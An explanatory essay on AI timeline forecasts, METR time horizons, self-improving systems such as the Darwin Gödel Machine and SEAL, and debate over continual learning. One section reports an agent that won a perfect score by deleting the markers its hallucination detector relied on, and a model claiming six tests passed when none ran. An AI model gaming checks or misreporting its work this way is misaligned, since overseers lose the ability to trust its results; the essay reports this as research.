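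By April 2026 the model's users had shortened their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR's January revision and new results for three models, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

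A rough calculation shows how much these two changes matter. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 12-hour 50% horizon, it was about 2.4 hours. Reaching three working years from there takes 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one year takes 9.7 doublings, or 39 months at four months each. The faster doublings account for most of the difference, but the lower requirement alone shortens the forecast by more than six months. That requirement is based on one forecaster's impression of one model. Counting 39 months from February 2026 gives a date of spring 2029. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is earlier because the full model allows progress to accelerate.

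That reliance on a guess was one reason for another revision in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and the dates depended heavily on the answer. The update therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required.

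Their favourite extrapolation uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. This simple version gives May 2028.

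The target is easier to define than a time horizon, but present uplift is harder to measure. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, which Lifland and colleagues thought was probably an exaggeration. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are kept, a present uplift of 1.2 would give a date in 2029, and an uplift of 4 would give September 2027.

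In the remaining method, the group fits the leading AI developer's revenue to its models' abilities, extrapolates, and guesses how much the company would be earning when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on things like how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

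All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results first, but admit that they may have steered towards their existing views. The median dates for the Automated Coder moved as follows:

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
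|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The August dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They also don't show how widely Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070. Lifland had added time for limitations that might be missing from the model and for shortages of training data. The group shortened its forecasts again in November.

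None of the three methods treats memory or continual learning separately. If an Automated Coder needs to learn on the job, a forecaster can account for that by requiring a longer horizon, assuming a slower trend, or adding extra years by hand. The time-horizon method handles this need well only if METR's long tasks already test that kind of learning.

### Whether long tasks test learning on the job

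METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that people and AI start with the same information. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project, and unwritten knowledge. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the software's maintainers. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. An AI with an eight-hour horizon might therefore be able to do only tasks that take an experienced employee half an hour to an hour and a half. If the ratio stayed the same as tasks grew longer, AI would reach any given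 horizon, measured by experienced employees' times, 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later, or 8 to 15 months at the current pace.

The ratio may well grow, because someone who has spent two years with a piece of software has a bigger advantage over a newcomer than someone who has spent a week with it. METR's trend cannot show this, because METR compares AI only with newcomers.

Defenders of the measure can reply that long tasks require much of the same ability. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. An AI that can complete a month-long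 task might pick up the background to a job as a new employee does. If it works several times faster than a person, it could even have time to relearn that background for every assignment.

This is a good argument about learning within a task, but a weaker one about learning from one task to the next. After finishing a month-long project, an employee starts the next one with better judgement, while the AI carries over at most its notes. METR's tests don't cover this, since each attempt starts afresh and ends when the software scores it.

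Unlike most ordinary work, the tasks are scored automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on problems of this kind. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's overall rating for this work still rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

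Results from inside AI companies give less support to the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons he estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

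Four months is a short period, and Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of measuring them. Some of the staff's requests may also have been impossible. Still, the finding fits with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Missing knowledge of the job could explain part of such shortfalls, but so could poor judgement or vague instructions, which better memory would not necessarily fix.

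## From May 2025: systems that rewrite their own code or weights

METR's trend tracks models that people improve between releases. In May and June 2025, three research groups described systems that made some of the improvements themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code around a language model, SEAL changes a model's weights, and AlphaEvolve speeds up the computing that trains future models.

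The program around a model, often called its scaffold, gives the model tools, fills its context window and sets how many times it tries a task. Engineers can read an edit to the scaffold and undo it, but the edit can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Changing the weights can add knowledge and skills, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. Changing how developers train the next model could affect everything about it, but the benefit comes only once that model exists. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, which leaves far too many possibilities to test. In practice, researchers let a system change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

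### The Gödel machine

The idea is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite helps.

The machine runs two routines side by side. One does the task, such as steering a robot, while the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its surroundings and its rewards. A typical measure of success is:

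*utility = expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life*

The search produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes searching further and perhaps finding something better, so a valid proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may easily prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

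Such proofs are almost never available for real AI systems. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some good rewrites. This didn't worry Schmidhuber, since people can't prove those statements either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out a more practical difficulty, which is that the effect of a change depends on details nobody can formalise. For example, a seemingly helpful tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if its model's training didn't prepare it for that tool.

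The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial version divides its time among programs that write proofs, giving longer programs smaller shares. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets 10⁻³⁰ of the time, so finding it can take about 10³⁰ times as many steps as running it. The machine could speed up its search, but only after finding a proof that doing so helps. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build such a self-rewriting system until capable language-model agents appeared.

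### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, and they keep the edited versions in an archive. The archive began with a single agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.

Each cycle starts by choosing a parent from the archive. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to this weight:

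*weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working offspring)*

The first factor is higher for agents that solve more test problems, and the second is higher for agents that have produced fewer offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. An agent that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it.

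Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software team, and the parent then makes that change to its own code. In one case, the parent's editing tool could change a file only by overwriting all of it. After the change, the tool could replace a single passage, and it reported an error if the passage was missing or appeared more than once. Many later improvements built on the agent with this new tool.

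The system then tests the new agent on ten programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents get another 140. Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later edit may turn a weak version into a good one. Two agents in the line that led to the eventual winner scored lower than their parents.

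### What the self-editing added

After 80 cycles the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, unedited | 20% | 14% |
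| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points, still occurred when the unimproved starting agent made all the edits. Self-editing accounts for the other 11 points, and the archive made a bigger difference. In the full run, 51% of the agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change, which is some evidence that improved agents were also better editors.

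The scores are probably a little generous. The best agent scored 38% on a small test but 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a drop to expect when picking the best of many agents on a small test. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The result was also well below those of the best commercial systems of mid-2025.

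The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. All the improvements were in the system's tools and working methods, such as trying a task several times and having a model choose the best answer. Zhang and colleagues say such a system could one day rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

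Since the edits were separate from the model, the researchers could swap in a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%, so a good scaffold can make a large difference. The Polyglot edits, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred much less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they raised the score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

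### An agent that removed the evidence

In another experiment, the goal was to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool calls and their results. When its context window got very full, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the software add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving how it handled invented calls. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its lineage, by deleting the code that added the markers. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found none, although the problem remained.

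The researchers had instructed the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from it. They found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the checks. A self-editing system therefore needs a test that it cannot change. SWE-bench comes closer to this, because a repair counts as working only if it passes the benchmark's own tests. But even a secure test measures only what its designers thought to include.

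### SEAL writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system developed at MIT that changes the model itself. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A fixed training program adjusts the weights using those notes, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning favours notes that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful training material.

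The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from a reading test called SQuAD. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained and tested it three times on every set to average out luck, which meant 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end chips. They then trained the model to write notes like the best set for each passage. The percentages of questions it answered correctly were:

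| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, which helps explain why a company can't just train a model on its documents and expect it to know them. For single passages, training on the passage rewritten as notes produced a gain of 7 points over the untrained model, and learning to write better notes raised that gain to about 14. With 200 passages, learning to write better notes added less than 3 points. Further rounds of reinforcement learning brought diminishing returns.

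The researchers chose passages that the model could already understand when they were in its context window, so saving each passage and reloading it would have been an easy alternative in this test. SEAL would be more useful for material too large to load every time.

In the second experiment, an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, worked on visual puzzles from ARC, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids. This time the model chose training settings from a menu instead of writing notes. The settings included whether to practise on rotated or resized copies of the examples and how fast to adjust the weights. The researchers trained it on 11 puzzles, then tested five choices of settings on each of eight others. Of the 40 attempts, 29 (72.5%) produced a correct answer, compared with eight (20%) before reinforcement learning.

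Settings designed by people solved all eight puzzles because the researchers had selected puzzles that good settings could solve. SEAL therefore learned to make sensible choices from a short list, but didn't discover a better way to train.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a stream of passages, updated the weights after each one and retested it on the earlier ones. Its scores fell gradually but did not collapse completely, and the researchers had added nothing to prevent forgetting, so later versions may do better. But the experiment covered only eight passages, and an assistant at work might need thousands of updates.

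SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it practises on. In the shop example, the manager's corrections come without such questions. Once trained, SEAL could still write notes on a correction and update its weights, but nothing would check whether the update had worked. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions. Checking each update took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than scoring an ordinary answer. Other methods of updating weights after release avoid some of these problems.

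### AlphaEvolve and the training of successors

AlphaEvolve has had the clearest practical effect of the three. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and a database selects promising programs for the models to build on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a faster way to split up large matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. This made an important operation in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

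Those two figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since automated experiments did in days what had taken experts weeks. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

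Gemini was helping to train its own successors, though only by making the training more efficient. Google's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to problems whose solutions could be scored automatically, and the circuit had to pass separate checks. Choices about what the next model should learn, and from which data, are much harder to score.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips. The system had found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory in two days, while a similar human effort had taken months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its large models. Google gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is unclear whether the savings there are growing with each generation.

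### The successors of 2026

Researchers soon improved on the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. It chooses parents mainly by their own scores, but a strong agent can have weak offspring. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by how well all its descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses more evidence for each edit. It can compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or draw on how an agent on another branch handled the same task.

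According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley group reported solving 34 of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), and the Mendel group reported solving 47 (78.3%). The Mendel group also reported 93.3% on Polyglot. These are the highest scores among the direct successors, but the groups used different language models, so some of the improvement over 2025 probably comes from better models. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit the procedure that generates its edits, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could change only in part.

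Other researchers asked whether AI agents could train a whole model. They mostly study post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *Athanor* (2026) calls post-training the part of building a successor that is open to study. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models each got the same Nvidia base model, 1,000 hours of chip time and six days to find the data, write the training code and choose the final version. All ten produced working assistants. The best, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and its standard assistant version across 12 benchmarks.

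This is a much bigger job than choosing from the settings SEAL offers. Still, the target was an existing model, and the agents were training another model, not themselves. With three more days and feedback from users, they made modest further gains on the benchmark. Some agents made their models' answers longer, and one model became more willing to help with harmful requests.

Improving several skills at once is harder. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) let agents choose only the training data and measured the effect on mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, raised the average score by 2.3 points, or 9.2% of its starting value. The gains were small, but they held on tests that the agent had not been optimising for.

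One reason may be that agents seldom rethink a plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 post-training attempts and found that agents changed strategy between successive training runs only 2.1% of the time. They carried out their plans well, and more experience improved their execution but not their choice of strategy. A single instruction partway through raised the result by up to 17 points over what the agent achieved on its own with the same budget.

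### Whether AGI needs self-modification

People learn new jobs without redesigning their brains. An accountant who learns new software changes the connections between her brain cells, but she doesn't choose which connections change and can't rewrite the process that changes them. If engineers reliably retrained an AI every night, it would also learn without modifying itself, and it could meet a definition of AGI based on what an educated adult can do.

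One objection is that people change how they learn. A student may switch from rereading to practice tests, and a manager may drop a plan that keeps failing. Schmidhuber asks whether humans are themselves a kind of Gödel machine and answers, "We do not know. We think they better be." But an AI can change its strategy without changing its code or weights, by writing a different plan in its context window. The agents that stuck with failing training strategies were free to try others but lacked the judgement to switch, and that judgement does seem necessary for AGI.

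Self-editing is also a poor sign that AGI is close. A scaffold is ordinary software, so any AI as good as a human programmer could edit its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine did so using a 2024 model that was far from AGI. An AGI would also still be an AGI if a company forbade it to edit its own code. The exception is when the forecast is for a system such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose whole job is to improve AI systems.

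Most definitions of AGI, then, don't require self-modification, but it could speed up research on the abilities they do require. Suppose reliable continual learning needs four more years of research at today's pace. If AI doubles that pace after the first year, the research takes two and a half years. If AI instead cuts the total time by 1%, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's training, it saves about two weeks.

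A runaway acceleration would also require each improvement to make the next one easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that this can happen, since its edited agents were better editors than the original. But SEAL's gains levelled off after two rounds, and the second stage of *RSI Arena* added little. These experiments were small, and the most expensive run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost less than a month's pay for an AI researcher at a leading lab. Their modest results are weak evidence about what a company could achieve with thousands of agents and its own models to train, so forecasters also try to measure directly how much AI speeds up research inside the labs.

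## June 2025: the argument that learning on the job is the main obstacle

The self-improving systems of mid-2025 worked on problems that software could score. Most office work has no such score, and Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that AI would not take over much of it until models could learn a job by doing it. The essay appeared on 2 June 2025. Its argument runs as follows:

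1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice, more than because of their raw intelligence.
2. Language models don't improve with practice after release.
3. No obvious method would let them do so within the next few years.
4. For some years, therefore, AI will do many separate tasks fairly well without being able to replace the people who hold the jobs.

Patel argued largely from his own experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays. These are short tasks that start and end with text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. Rewording the instructions never produced the improvement he saw in his human editors, who noticed small things for themselves and worked out what his audience liked.

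He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong, and the next pupil reads them before trying to play Charlie Parker. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. A model that starts every session from the same weights is in the same position as each new pupil, and an ordinary user can teach it only through written instructions.

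Companies can use reinforcement learning to teach a model new skills, but Patel objected that they would have to build a separate practice environment for each part of an editor's job. A smarter model might turn a manager's general comments into its own exercises, much as SEAL wrote its own training notes. Patel thought this would be very hard for ordinary work and doubted that one method would suit many kinds of job.

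Patel did find that models learned within a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summarising the session into notes didn't solve the problem. The coding agent Claude Code, which summarises long sessions, often undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even worse outside software, where people write down less of what they know.

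Mowshowitz answered these points in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up far more and use tools written for the job. A user can also send the same "pupil" back in the same state as often as necessary. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, he could save some and load them at the start of every session. For the coding problem, Mowshowitz suggested leaving a comment in the code to explain each improvement, though he didn't know whether this worked yet.

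Fixes like these would probably work for preferences that Patel can show in a few examples, but someone still has to notice each lesson before saving it.

The essay also disputes a claim by Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on each office task to automate white-collar work within five years. Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because AI would take over many tasks but couldn't build up the background knowledge needed to work as an employee. His figure is a judgement, not a calculation. His own work may also not be typical, as Mowshowitz points out that most hours of office work are much less individual than making Patel's podcast.

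### Taxes by 2028 and any office job by 2032

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the tax authority. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

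Patel based the tax date on a comparison with language models. He thought that AI's ability to operate a computer was at the level of GPT-2, and that doing a business's taxes would require the equivalent of GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. He gave three reasons to expect slow progress. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each training attempt takes a lot of time and computing power. Models can't learn from a large stock of recorded computer use, as they could with text. Even ideas that look simple take a long time to put into practice. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length.

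Mowshowitz replied that tax work breaks down into small steps that are easy to check, such as downloading the right receipt. He also thought building o1 took only about four months once OpenAI knew the idea worked. Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, had told Patel in May 2025 that computer use was not fundamentally different from programming. He said it was slightly harder to score, and that the labs had put more effort into programming because it was more valuable.

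Patel offered less support for the 2032 date. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and he thought it plausible that another seven years would be enough to find a way.

He also thought that AGI would probably arrive either by about 2030 or much later. The computation used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. He expected limits on chips, electricity and money to end that growth around 2030, leaving better algorithms as the main source of progress. The chance of AGI in any given year would then fall, and if his two bets resolved late, the world might still look fairly normal in the 2040s.

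### One model that learns every job

Patel's view of continual learning also led him to expect sudden change once researchers achieved it. An experienced accountant can pass on only part of what she knows to a colleague, but copies of an AI start with identical weights, so a company could in principle combine what they all learn. If 10,000 copies each worked for a week, the combined model would gain about 190 years of work experience. Patel wrote that such a model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvement in algorithms.

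This acceleration would come from ordinary use across the economy, whereas the usual picture of an intelligence explosion has AI systems inside a lab designing ever better successors. There would probably be some warning, because competition pushes labs to release new methods early. Patel expected to see a flawed version of continual learning well before one that worked as well as a person's. He still held this combination of views six months later, and the subtitle of *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes him as "explosively bullish in the long term".

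Pooling is harder than the argument implies. If each copy learns by changing its weights, the company has to merge thousands of sets of changes without some overwriting others, which would be catastrophic forgetting on a larger scale. If the copies write notes instead, merging is easy, but Patel's objection to notes applies. Much of what an employee learns is also specific to one employer. For example, a video editor's knowledge of Patel's taste is of little use to a different podcast. Pooling would work best for skills that many employers need, such as reading a balance sheet or negotiating with suppliers.

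### Kokotajlo's reply: automated research would bring the date forward

Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel mostly agreed. He expected a superhuman coder by early 2028 and thought this roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. Their one serious disagreement was over continual learning. Kokotajlo gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He argued that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research and that fully automated research would speed it up further, so an advance that seemed likely to take until 2032 would come within months.

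Suppose continual learning would arrive at the end of 2032 without AI speeding up the research. At the start of 2028, five years of research would remain, so finishing within that year would take an average pace five times the normal one. If the speed-up began at the start of 2030 instead, three years of research would remain, and the same fivefold pace would finish it in about seven months. The forecast for continual learning therefore depends heavily on when AI automates research and how much that speeds it up.

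Some of the research may be hard to speed up. It could take six months to test whether an assistant learns a job as well as a person would in that time, however many AI programmers a lab has. Simulated workplaces would shorten the wait only if they resembled real ones closely enough.

Kokotajlo didn't think progress depended on a single breakthrough. In AI 2027, a company retrains its model on fresh data every week and later every day, including more and more data from real work. This crude method appears in early 2027, and better ones replace it by the middle of the year. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought AGI could well be a long way off but doubted that models' inability to learn on the job was a good reason to think so. He saw it as the sort of limitation that lasts until someone discovers a trick, as happened when reinforcement learning taught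 models to reason step by step. If he was right, it is hard to predict how much longer the problem will take from the time researchers have already spent on it.

### Greenblatt's reply: a difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also agreed with much of the essay. He saw a 50% chance of dramatic change by about 2032 and doubted that the AI of 2025 could automate most white-collar work. But he rejected Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from the way people learn.

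Greenblatt thought that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting. They either hear this from a colleague or judge the result themselves. An AI could learn from the same two signals, but less well, because it is less reliable at judging its own work and has lower sample efficiency, meaning that it learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt thought AI was improving at both.

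Self-checking has to be reliable because training will exploit any weakness in it. An assistant that rewards itself for reports that look right will learn to make them look right whether or not they are. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did something similar when it removed the markers that exposed invented tool calls. Users' reactions are unreliable too. Douglas told Patel that he sometimes rejected a suggestion from Claude that was 90% right and copied out the part he wanted. A system that counted every rejection as a failure would learn to avoid suggestions that were mostly right.

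Low sample efficiency matters most for knowledge that only one employer can supply. Suppose a person learns an editing preference after three corrections and a model needs 300. At one correction a day, the model takes ten months. If a thousand podcasters want the same thing, the developer can collect 300 corrections in a morning and give every copy of the model the skill. Greenblatt expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with methods like this, plus more computation and purpose-built practice tasks. That could produce very capable AI that is still slow to learn the habits of a particular office.

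He also thought that something other than learning on the job held AI back on most useful tasks. In software, for example, AI could not yet match a person given three hours, mostly because it was easily confused and bad at working independently. Even for Patel's podcast, he thought simple retraining with a little reinforcement learning would probably have been enough, but no company offered it as an easy feature. Nathan Lambert went further in his newsletter Interconnects, arguing that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special algorithm.

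### A human lifetime and a training run

Greenblatt used a rough calculation to show how powerful human-like learning would be. He put the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon:

*10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes*

If an AI could learn as much from each experience as the most able people, using no more computation than a brain, one training run could give it 3,300 lifetimes of learning. It would then be far more capable than any person. Companies already had nearly enough computing power, but no such AI existed. Greenblatt concluded that AI would either keep learning less from each experience than people do, or need more computation than a brain to learn as much. If it needed a thousand times as much, the same run would provide only 3.3 lifetimes of learning.

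The conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure for the brain's computation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rate Cotra used in 2020, Greenblatt's estimate for a lifetime would cover only about ten years. But even if the brain does a hundred times more computation than he assumed, the training run still amounts to 33 lifetimes. A more important limitation is that a company would also need thousands of lifetimes' worth of useful experience, which is easier to find for programming than for managing a small business.

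Learning from few examples is also different from learning with little computation. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a ten-year-old's brain performs 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. Cotra estimated that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it would have to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 a second, to match that. By this measure, Cotra thought Claude seemed significantly more efficient than the child. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train Claude, whose training data probably included a great deal about Pokémon.

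The calculation suggests that Patel's 2032 milestone is harder to reach than AGI by some definitions. An AI that learned any office job as efficiently as a person would probably become superhuman soon afterwards, as Patel expected. A less efficient learner could still match people at most mental work if its developers gave it enough practice first. Greenblatt thought AI would probably fully automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

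### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Douglas was right about software. In May 2025, he said that within a year AI agents would be able to do close to a day of a junior engineer's work. Nine months later, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Patel's essay, Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of December 2026 an AI would be able to gather the receipts for a tax return, email people for invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. They had been more cautious in the interview. Douglas was confident about company expense reports, but said an AI would do the full job only "if someone cares about it", meaning if a lab trained a model to interpret the tax code.

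AI can now do much of the work of filling in tax forms. Superhuman AI's *Perplexity Computer does your taxes* describes an agent that completed US federal forms in spring 2026 from documents the user uploaded, and advises readers to check its work. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) reports on an agent that is supposed to do nearly all the work of preparing an individual return. In October, *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) covered a product that gives tax professionals a draft to review.

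The harder part of the forecast is the week of chasing people and paperwork. In August Cotra found no clear case of an AI organising even a child's birthday party for about 20 guests from start to finish, although it seemed to have the necessary abilities. Models also make too many bookkeeping mistakes to work unsupervised. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, such as reconciling two sets of records. The best model met 56.4% of the marking criteria, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. Newer models did better on the audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), where the best produced fully correct work 69% of the time, but the paper still advises professional oversight.

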